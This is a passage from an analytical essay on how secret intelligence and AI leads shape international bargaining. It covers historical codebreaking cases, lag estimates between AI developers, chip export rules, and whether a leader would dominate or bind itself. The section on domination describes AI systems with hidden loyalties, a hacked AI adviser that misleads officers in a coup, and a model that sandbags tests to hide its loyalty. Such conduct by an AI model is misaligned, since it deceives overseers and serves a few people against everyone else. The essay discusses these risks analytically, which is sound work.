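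4. Hughes's original 10 to 6, which the delegation should avoid if possible.

Other telegrams undermined Kato's arguments. On 2 December, he told Hughes that the demand for a 10 to 7 ratio came from Tokyo and that the government and parliament supported it. Hughes could see from the telegrams that the delegation had thought of the demand first and that Tokyo was ready to accept less. Tokyo also admitted to its delegates that it was guiding newspapers to support the demand, which made Japanese public opinion a less convincing reason for Hughes to give way. Kato warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than 60% of American strength.

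Tokyo gave up the 10 to 7 ratio on 10 December. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the three powers agreed not to add fortifications in a large part of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. These terms were roughly Japan's third position. Hughes conceded little by agreeing not to add fortifications, because leading senators had already said that Congress would not pay for them.

### How much the telegrams mattered

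Markle argues that the telegrams confirmed Hughes's position without changing it. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent its list, Hughes told the American ambassador in Japan that he would stand by his original proposal. The ambassador had already reported, from ordinary conversations, that there was no reason to make large concessions. Ferris adds that Britain also wanted a 10 to 6 ratio, and that the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go.

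Ferris still considers the codebreaking fundamental to the American success, because Hughes learned from it that Japan would give way if he waited. The two accounts are compatible, since Hughes didn't need the telegrams to choose his demand, but they may have helped him keep to it when the talks were stuck. The chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, feared that the conference might fail over the ratio. A negotiator who shared that fear and couldn't read Japan's instructions might have settled for 10 to 6.5.

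The advantage did not last long. Japan had scrapped far fewer ships than the United States or Britain, and it then built up to its limits while the United States did not. Ferris estimates that the real strengths of the British, American and Japanese navies soon approached 5:4:3. At that ratio, Japan had 75% of American strength, more than it had asked for in Washington.

The bureau also helped in a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where undersea telegraph cables met. According to Nedved (2023), the bureau learned that Japan would give the Americans what they wanted on the cables if they respected Japan's right to govern the island. This information pointed to a deal that both sides could accept.

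### What happened when Yardley told

The State Department withdrew its support in 1929, and the bureau closed. Yardley, who needed money, revealed the operation in *The American Black Chamber* (1931), which became a bestseller in Japan. According to an article republished by Bunk, a history website, the Japanese government bought more than 100 copies and sent them to its missions abroad to encourage stronger codes. NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) says some other countries changed their codes too.

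The political damage is harder to measure. Ferris argues that the publicity discredited both the naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had signed them. The treaties remained in effect until Japan withdrew in 1936, according to the U.S. Army's account of the conference. But the Japanese navy had demanded a 70% ratio for smaller warships in 1927 and 1930, before Yardley's book came out, so the disclosure did not create the opposition to the treaties, though it probably gave opponents a better argument.

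### Geneva and London

Britain had codebreakers at least as good as Yardley's, and their experience shows that good information doesn't always help. At the 1927 Geneva naval conference, Britain could read the main American and Japanese codes, but the talks still collapsed. Britain wanted more cruisers than Congress would pay to match, and the Americans would not accept a treaty that left them with fewer. In the basic bargaining model, this may mean there was no bargaining range.

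At the 1930 London conference, Britain read the telegrams of every other delegation. Japan again wanted 70% of American strength in smaller warships, especially heavy cruisers. The British negotiator Robert Craigie knew from conversations and decrypted messages what each side needed. He quietly suggested that the United States keep the right to 18 heavy cruisers but delay starting three of them until the end of the treaty period. This gave Japan almost 70% in practice while preserving the American right to all 18.

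Craigie did much the same job as Forethought's proposed AI mediator, but he worked for one of the parties, and the others had not agreed to share their secrets with him. Ferris thinks Craigie could have found the solution without the decrypts, but with much more difficulty.

Britain used some of its other information less well. It learned that Japanese naval officers were determined to block the deal, so the British and Americans pressed the government in Tokyo to accept it. The pressure irritated the ministers who already supported the deal, and Japanese newspapers found out about it. Codebreakers also took more than a month to decode one alarming message from the Japanese navy, and Britain then overestimated the risk that Japan would work with France to wreck the conference.

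A government that knows a rival's weakness doesn't always demand more. Britain knew that Japan feared the cost of a new building race, but it accepted Japan's 60% ratio in battleships as legitimate and did not try to lower it. Britain also knew that Japan's civilian delegates would struggle to win support for the treaty at home, which made it more willing to let Japan gain further concessions. Ferris judges that Japan did best at the London conference and Britain did worst, mainly because the British prime minister had conceded so much to the Americans before it began.

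### San Francisco, 1945

In the spring of 1945, while fifty countries met in San Francisco to write the Charter of the United Nations, American codebreakers were reading French and Latin American messages. *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime: Codebreaking and the Birth and Structure of the United Nations* (Schlesinger, 1995) connects the two.

The United States got most of what it wanted in San Francisco, including a veto in the Security Council, but it is hard to say how much codebreaking contributed. Britain and the Soviet Union also wanted a veto and had agreed two months earlier on how it would work. Many smaller countries needed American help after the war. The decrypts could have shown which of them would resist and what they might accept instead, but the United States would have had a strong position without that information.

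The Charter is still in force. It was fifty years old when Schlesinger's article appeared, and nearly every country had joined, so revealing how the Americans had negotiated was unlikely to undo it. The naval treaties were less secure because one of the three main parties already resented them and could leave.

### Crypto AG

The United States later read other governments' messages by controlling the company that sold them cipher machines. In June 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became joint owners of Crypto AG, a Swiss firm. According to the National Security Archive, they paid $5.75 million, and Washington then controlled nearly everything about the business, including whom it hired and how it weakened its products. The Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership to 1994. Swissinfo reports that more than 100 countries bought the machines.

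Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, and the German and Swiss broadcasters who worked with him made the full story public. Two of the episodes they describe involved major negotiations. American intelligence read the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo when President Jimmy Carter hosted the leaders of Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. It also read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in Tehran in 1979. In the Falklands War and the Iran–Iraq War, the operation provided useful military intelligence.

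These accounts show that the United States had access, but not that access changed the terms of either deal. In an interview quoted by a reader of Schneier's *More on Crypto AG* (2020), Miller said the intercepts gave American officials "deep insight" and "an upper hand almost". As mediator at Camp David, the United States mainly wanted an agreement. Knowing Egypt's real position could have helped it find one or led it to press Egypt harder than Israel, but the published evidence doesn't show which. The intercepts did not bring quick success with Iran, which held the hostages for 444 days.

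The peace treaty that followed Camp David was more than forty years old when the operation became public, and it remained in force afterward. Switzerland suspended exports of Crypto products, but by then the United States had been reading messages encrypted with them for decades.

Crypto AG worked best against countries that had to buy encryption from others. The Soviet Union and China used their own technology (*What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US Overseas Espionage*, The Diplomat, 2020). The United States therefore had a much greater information lead over allies and weaker states than over its main rivals.

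A government that negotiated through a foreign company's AI delegate could be as exposed as Crypto AG's customers. Anyone who could read the delegate's instructions, including the worst terms it could accept, would have the equivalent of Tokyo's list of 28 November without breaking a code or forecasting anything.

### The Gilpatric speech

In October 1961, the United States instead revealed what it knew. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had kept up the missile bluff of the 1950s, and John Kennedy had believed it when he ran for president. Satellites, which both countries later used to check arms agreements, helped show that the United States was far ahead in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said so in a public speech, which *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* credits with destroying the myth of a Soviet lead.

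Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but Gilpatric's speech showed him that the Americans knew too. It also showed everyone else he had been trying to impress how few there were. The speech made his bluff useless, but it's not clear that it won the United States any concession. Khrushchev had been threatening to end Western rights in Berlin if there was no settlement by the end of the year, but he dropped that deadline a few days before the speech.

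In May 1962, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. One explanation is that the speech pushed him to do this. He could no longer pretend to have enough long-range missiles, and building them would take years, but he already had shorter-range ones that could reach the United States from Cuba. In his memoirs, he said the missiles would have protected Cuba and also evened out the balance of power.

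Other sources explain the deployment differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine emphasises Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak, which he formed after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba and a summit in Vienna, both in the first half of 1961. The documentary project JFK: The Last Speech treats the deployment as part of a deliberate high-risk policy that Khrushchev announced to Soviet leaders in January 1962. The speech came three months before that announcement, so it could have contributed to the policy, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

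Khrushchev's own explanations don't establish his motive. The Cold War International History Project (2024) has published what he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to remove the missiles. By then he had good reason to give a motive that made the outcome look like a success, such as saving Cuba from invasion.

The imbalance probably mattered more than the speech. Khrushchev would have wanted more missiles within reach of the United States even if Gilpatric had said nothing. But while the bluff worked, he could put off addressing his weakness, and after the speech he no longer could. A leader that reveals its superior information may therefore push a follower to strengthen its actual position instead of accepting worse terms. Theoretical models describe a different risk, that a rival will commit itself first or refuse to trade.

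### The cases we know about

Documented cases are a biased sample, and they probably make codebreaking look more useful than it usually was. Many became public because someone wanted to boast about a success or expose a scandal. Yardley did both, and an American officer who reviewed his book for the army in 1931 found many exaggerations in it, although he thought the basic facts were correct. Agencies that write their own secret histories also have reason to emphasise their successes, and intercepts that made no difference attract less attention.

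It may also make secrets look harder to keep than they are, since we can't count operations that nobody has revealed. Markle could trace the Japanese telegrams from 1921 partly because they survived in a second Yardley manuscript, which federal marshals seized in 1933 and the government kept from the public for about fifty years. Even with the telegrams, it is hard to know what they changed. Ferris notes that the people who read such messages often didn't record how they interpreted them or what they did as a result.

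## How long could one actor keep such tools to itself?

Britain and the United States could read other countries' telegrams until someone revealed the operation or the victims changed their codes. A lead in AI usually ends when a follower builds or copies something equally good. Most recent estimates put the best Chinese general-purpose models, and the best ones anyone can download, four to nine months behind the best American ones. Nobody has measured the lag for AI coordination tools, so applying these figures to them takes some guesswork. Estimates of longer leads depend on forecasts or on analogies with older technologies.

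### Leads in earlier technologies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a table of strategic technology races to help judge how far ahead a leading AI project might get. He lists a lead of 49 months for the fission bomb, which matches the time between the first American and Soviet tests. The leads for some other Cold War firsts were very different.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lead |
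|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, early 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |

The length of these leads depends on what counts as matching the leader. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test, but it was a simpler and weaker kind. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, while the first American in space made only a suborbital flight. The United States first put an astronaut in orbit ten months after Gagarin's flight.

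The leads in space were short because both countries already had large rockets, whereas a bomb required a new industry. Even Britain, which had worked on the American bomb, needed years to build plants to make the material for its own. Soviet spies probably shortened the American lead by a year or two. Hiroshima also shortened it by proving that the bomb worked, so other countries didn't have to fear spending a fortune on something impossible.

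Proof that something can be done also speeds up AI development. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives two examples in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A government that kept a negotiating tool secret would not give its rivals this proof.

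### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while developers keep closed models on their own servers. Epoch AI compares the two using an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no existing model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in an earlier analysis covering 2023 to October 2025.

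The four-month estimate favors the followers. It counts an open model as caught up once its score is statistically hard to tell apart from the leading model's. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points is also about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

The lag between countries is longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

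The lag in hacking ability is similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in 2026 and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

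Newer figures are towards the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In a discussion published by the think tank CFR, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

Public tests may make followers look better than they are, because developers can train models to do well on familiar questions. In October 2026, the ranking company Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of the score came from private questions or hidden answers. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although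 its developer had promised to release its weights and had not yet done so. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind. The new index also gave more weight to practical tasks, so private questions may not explain the whole change.

A follower can still be ahead in one skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first in one of the nine tests in the new index, and no model led in all of them. A follower might also lead in negotiation, since Liang and Xu found that a model's bargaining habits can matter more than its general capability.

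All these figures compare models that developers have announced or released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it privately, and releases it in April. If a rival releases an equally capable model in August, the public lag is four months, but the company had the capability alone for seven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the Chinese lag for this reason, bringing it to about nine. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, based on American developers often holding back their best models while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If the leader never released its best model, comparisons of public releases would miss the lead entirely.

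### Why months can mislead

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. A follower that is four months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, and a quarter if it doubles every two. In general, a lag of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*, where *D* is the doubling time in months.

| Lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 4 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 2 months |
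|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 91 times |

These numbers only make sense if "capability" has a unit. METR, a research nonprofit, measures it by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. A factor of four on that scale might separate an agent that can do a two-hour analysis of a draft treaty from one that can do a full day's work. The better agent wouldn't necessarily win a deal four times as good, because skill can only move a deal within the bargaining range.

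Most estimates also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is slightly different from lead time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Lead time is the forward-looking gap, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

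The number of months a follower is behind can differ quite a lot from the number it needs to match the leader's current capability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports estimates that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in September 2026. Open models were 4.4 months behind on METR's measure, but their capability was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models had improved by 0.8 of a doubling in those 4.4 months, and open models would need about 3.1 months to make the same gain. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

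That seems unlikely after the results on private questions, and Mozilla advocates open models. The same calculation can also go the other way. If the leader has been doubling every four months and the follower doubles every eight, a backward-looking gap of four months means the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current level.

### Copying the leader

Followers have stayed this close with far less computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers win back about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the actual lag at about six and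 a half months, which fits that estimate. However, there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

Distillation works well up to a point. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek trained smaller models with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of maths problems, close to R1's 97.3%. A model with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%, and only 33.8% on difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but probably not all of it.

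American companies are trying to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. For example, resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts. When an agent works on a customer's computer, the customer can also still see its actions, even if its reasoning is hidden. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

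A government that negotiated against the leader's AI delegate would also see the delegate's messages and offers and could train its own agent on them. But a few summits would produce very little training material, whereas the Chinese company MiniMax collected about 13 million exchanges with Claude in one campaign that Anthropic disclosed. A negotiating service with thousands of business customers would therefore be much easier to copy than a delegate used only for treaties.

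Theft could end a lead much faster. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive, as would those of a closed model of similar size. Running the model is harder. Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points lower on the general index than the best open model overall. A thief might therefore get an equal tool but be able to run far fewer copies of it than the leader, who would keep that advantage.

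The leader can also lose its monopoly if any other developer releases the weights of a model that is nearly as good. Every follower would get the weights at once, and nobody could recall the copies. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, but restrictions would mostly affect Americans' use of them.

### Chips and the November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies using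 data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have their ultimate parent there. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

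Suppliers also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. But the rule removes a separate control on exporting the weights of some advanced models. The Biden administration introduced that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it.

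Going by the Institute for Progress's figures, the rule alone may not lengthen the American lead much. If 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds about 3.25 months. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their computing power, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, adding only 1.3 months to the lead. Losing a third would add 1.9 months. The real effect could be larger, because the rented chips are probably better for training than many of the chips Chinese companies have at home.

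Early reports suggest the rule is having some effect, but a week or so is too short to separate its effects from those of earlier shortages. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published on 27 November, says Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to chips. It suggests the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as distillation gets harder. Restrictions also encourage followers to find substitutes, and DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027.

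Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from both measures. The Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months supports the lower end of that range. If the same relationship held, reaching 24 months through computing power alone would require about a 170-fold advantage.

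### Would AI research widen the lead?

AI systems now help to build their successors. Epoch AI points out that the companies with the most computing power can use more copies of the best models for their own research. In April 2026 it thought this benefit was still modest but would probably grow within a few years. Their lead in capability could then widen even if their lead in computing power stayed the same.

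The argument against a long lead is that ideas spread when researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and when followers study what the leader releases. Epoch AI doubts that this favours followers as much as people think, because the leader can also copy followers, especially if they publish their models.

Even if leakage kept the follower a constant number of months behind, the gap in capability could still grow. Suppose the follower always learns the leader's methods four months late. If AI-driven research cuts the leader's doubling time from four months to two, the follower drops from half the leader's capability to a quarter. To stay at half, it would have to cut its delay to two months. Some delays are hard to shorten. Even if the follower learned everything on the day of a release, it would still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. If capability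 doubled every month, the training time alone would leave the follower behind by a factor of eight.

A leader could slow the copying by keeping its best models to itself. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held every model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the true gap might not shrink. But a company that sells nothing has less money for chips, while competitors that sell their tools can reinvest the revenue and buy from one another. Rich investors might fund such a company for a few years, and a government could fund it for longer. A state is therefore better able than a company to withhold a model until AI-driven research has turned a small lead into a large one.

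### From a model to a working tool

A foreign ministry can't benefit fully from a better model on the day it arrives. A forecasting system needs intelligence data, a delegate needs instructions that officials have thought through, and an auditor needs the other side's trust. A government with better spies or more experienced negotiators could therefore keep an advantage after its rival got the same model. Practice alone can also add to a lead. In Kong and colleagues' trade simulation, agents improved over 20 games by remembering earlier ones.

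In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that military innovations spread more slowly when they cost a lot and when armed forces have to reorganise to use them. Few navies mastered aircraft carriers, which required both money and reorganisation. Downloading a negotiating agent costs little, but diplomats may resist letting it shape their offers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, benefited countries most when they spread through the whole economy, which took decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers. The country that invented such a technology did not necessarily gain the most from it.

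In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian similarly distinguishes having the best models from spreading or selling AI. People often treat success in one as evidence of success in the other.

The time it takes to put a model to use can lengthen a lead or cancel it. Suppose the leader gets a model in January and needs a year to prepare its data and staff, so it has a working tool the following January. The follower gets an equal model in August, seven months after the leader. If the follower has been preparing with an older model since the first January, it can also have a working tool by the second, and the leader has no lead. If the follower starts preparing only in August, the lead is seven months if it needs one year and 19 months if it needs two.

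Trust is less predictable. A leader could spend years persuading others to accept its auditor, and smaller countries might accept a follower's auditor sooner if they feared the leader more than the follower.

### A range of lead times

The table gives approximate lead times for different situations. The adoption figures come from the example above, and the estimate for theft is a guess.

| Follower's situation | Approximate lead | Main assumption |
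|---|---|---|
| Steals the model's weights | Days or weeks | It has enough chips to run the model |
| Downloads the best open-weight model | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI's general index is a fair guide to the tool |
| Builds its own model and learns from the leader's | About 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 | The leader releases its best models promptly |
| Does the same, but the leader holds models back | About 9 months | ChinaTalk's allowance of two months is right |
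| Builds its own model without copying | 13 to 14 months | The leader has 16 times the computing power, and past trends continue |
| Faces tighter chip controls and can't copy | 12 to 24 months | Anthropic's forecast is right |
| Gets a model after 7 months, then has to prepare to use it | 7 to 19 months | It needs one to two years, and the leader needs one |

Most of these figures compare countries, or closed models with open ones. A single American company probably has a much shorter lead over its closest competitors, since models from different companies score highest on different tests. It could keep a coordination tool to itself for long only if those competitors chose not to build one or the government stopped them from selling one.

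Even a short lead could decide a short negotiation. Japan gave up its demand for a 10 to 7 ratio about a month after the Washington Naval Conference opened, so a four-month lead would have been long enough. An actor that knows it is behind can try to postpone the talks until it has caught up. This works if waiting does it little harm and the gap is closing, but if AI research is widening the gap, waiting makes its position worse.

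The leader may also misjudge how much time it has. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many Americans see China as catching up even when tests show it consistently months behind. A leader with that fear could rush to use an advantage it was not about to lose.

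## Would a leader dictate terms or restrain itself?

A leader that has time to use its advantage must still choose how to use it. Some writers on AI expect a large enough lead to end in domination by one state, company or small group. Others think a leader would gain more by accepting limits on its own power. Both views rest on theory and historical analogy, but there is also some evidence of actual conduct from 2026, when the American government and two AI companies had to decide who could use the strongest models.

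### The case for domination

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, technological or otherwise, that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. In the basic bargaining model, two states, A and B, divide 100 units, and each would lose 10 units in a war. A has roughly this kind of advantage when its probability of winning a war is 0.9. B would then expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 units from fighting, so it would hand over everything. A leader can dictate terms with a smaller lead. If A's probability of winning is 0.8, B can still insist on 10 units, but A decides whether B gets any more.

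The argument that an AI lead would end in domination needs four premises:

1. The lead is large.
2. It gives the leader power over others.
3. The leader wants to use that power.
4. Nobody can stop it.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument a 24% chance. That is unlikely, but still a high risk for an outcome that might be impossible to reverse.

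In Bostrom's account, the size of a decisive lead depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish the transition before its closest rival starts it. If it takes many years, several projects will go through it at the same time. A lead of four to nine months could therefore be decisive or hardly matter. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives three reasons to expect the gap to widen: rising costs will leave fewer developers competing, AI may speed up the leader's own research, and governments may merge projects for security. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the rapid improvement might never start, or might stop early and let the others catch up.

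A leader still has to turn even a large lead into power. 80,000 Hours says it could do this by seizing existing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, or weakening other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. But it notes that having very good AI doesn't automatically put anyone in charge, and that people who are powerful today will fight to keep their power. The nuclear monopoly supports this objection, since the United States held it and still did not get its way over Romania. The premise that a lead brings power is weakest for coordination tools on their own, which don't shift the bargaining range as a military advantage does.

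Bostrom gave some reasons why a leader might not want to dominate. Most people and states avoid large gambles, and a state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. People also have moral limits, and large organisations struggle to agree on anything so drastic. He thought these constraints would be much weaker for an AI system with its own goals. They are also weaker for people when the risk is small. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power would act only if an easy chance arose. If so, a leader's good behaviour when its lead is small is poor evidence of what it would do with a large one.

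Others may still be able to stop the leader. Rival states could threaten sabotage or withhold chips, and courts, legislatures and employees could resist at home. Forethought hopes that powerful people will support safeguards early, because none of them can be sure who will later be able to seize power. But the leader's opponents have to notice the danger in time. When Forethought wrote its report, American developers did not have to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. Forethought adds that a model secretly loyal to a few people could deliberately do badly on tests.

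### Exclusive access within one country

The leader might also be a small group within a state. Forethought identifies three separate dangers that could help such a group stage a coup:

- officials might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them;
- developers might build systems with hidden loyalties;
- a few people might have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else.

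The first two work only if governments or armed forces use the systems. Exclusive access could be dangerous even if they don't, because the group could use its AI to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

Several of the abilities on Forethought's list overlap with those of coordination tools. A president with sole access to an excellent AI strategic adviser could use it to form alliances, find loopholes in the constitution and work out which opponents would give way. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser and use it to predict what others will do. A few plotters hack it so that it tells everyone a coup already has broad support. The plotters succeed because each officer thinks resistance would be hopeless and doesn't resist.

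Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one. It also says that all three dangers depend on AI far more capable than the AI that existed in April 2025. Forethought wants the public to have access to general strategic abilities if possible, and otherwise at least legislators, auditors and many people inside each AI project.

A concentration of power at home would also affect bargaining abroad. Other countries can rely on a government's promises partly because courts, voters and officials make them hard to break. If a small group could govern without those checks, other countries would have less reason to rely on its promises, even if it meant to keep them.

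### Why a leader might bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry made the best-known case that a leading state can gain from restraint. He studied what the winners did after major wars, when one state was suddenly much stronger than the rest. Such a state can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or try to build an order they accept as legitimate by agreeing to rules and institutions that limit how it uses its power. Weaker states accept its leadership in return, because the rules protect them from domination and abandonment. The leader then has less need to force others to comply, and rules that favour it may survive after its advantage has shrunk.

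Suppose a leader can impose terms that give it 80 of 100 units a year, but its lead will last only five years. After that, its resentful followers will hold it to 40. If it binds itself to shared rules now, it will get 65 a year during its lead and 60 a year afterwards, because the others will have got used to the rules and find them hard to replace. Restraint gives the leader 15 fewer units a year for five years, or 75 fewer in total, and then 20 more a year. It leaves the leader better off if the leader cares about at least the first four years after its lead ends.

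If the lead lasted 20 years, the leader would lose 300 units by restraining itself and need another 15 years to recover them. If the lead never ended, restraint would never leave it better off. The expected length of the lead is the main difference between Ikenberry's leader and Bostrom's. Ikenberry assumes that power eventually shifts, but a decisive strategic advantage might let its holder prevent that. A leader that expects its AI to keep it ahead permanently has much less reason to make concessions now for later benefits.

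The followers must also believe the promise, even though the leader could gain 15 units in each of the first five years by breaking its own rules. Ikenberry thought democracies could make such promises more credible, because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them, and because one politician can't easily undo a treaty. He also expected a wider gap in power to make this kind of settlement more likely, since the leader would have more to offer and more to preserve. A secret AI lead would fit these conditions badly, because followers can't judge whether a leader is holding back if they don't know what it can do.

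His cases support the theory to different degrees. After 1815, the European powers agreed to consult each other, but most were monarchies that could not bind themselves very firmly. In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, but the US Senate refused to let the country join. The settlement after 1945 fits the theory best. The United States helped create institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, and its allies gained both protection and a say in American decisions.

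Randall Schweller, another political scientist, challenged this reading in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001). He doubted that institutions restrain powerful states, and thought the Soviet threat better explained why the Western countries stayed together. Ikenberry answered that NATO and the other institutions survived the end of the Cold War. But their survival doesn't prove that they restrained the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation and against the wishes of several allies. It had also secured a veto before joining the United Nations.

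The post-1945 order is a mixed case by the definitions used here. The United States wrote many of the rules, but its allies received a substantial share of the gains and could influence later changes. The Soviet Union, its rival, stayed outside most of these arrangements. The case is therefore better evidence of a leader's restraint towards its allies than of its restraint towards the follower it fears most.

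### A coalition that leads first and shares later

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI by securing its supply chains, developing AI quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy. He hoped its remaining adversaries would eventually decide to stop competing and accept the same bargain rather than fight a superior opponent.

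The outcome would be hegemonic for those adversaries if they could not later revise the terms, and the essay leaves open whether they could. There is also a commitment problem, as with the Baruch Plan, because an adversary would have to stop competing first and then trust the coalition to keep sharing.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied within weeks in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that developers are closer to building AI that outperforms people at everything than to knowing how to control it, so both sides would lose if either finished the race. He distinguished this from an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He wanted each great power, out of self-interest, to impose safety standards on its own companies while keeping the benefits of narrower AI tools that people can control. The great powers could then press other countries to adopt the same standards.

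Tegmark's objection is strongest against racing to build the most powerful general systems. If he is right about control, the coalition would have nothing safe to offer. His alternative also requires less trust, since a government that fears losing control of its own AI has reason to regulate it whatever its rival does. But a government that thinks the danger is small, or that its rival will cheat, will draw a different conclusion.

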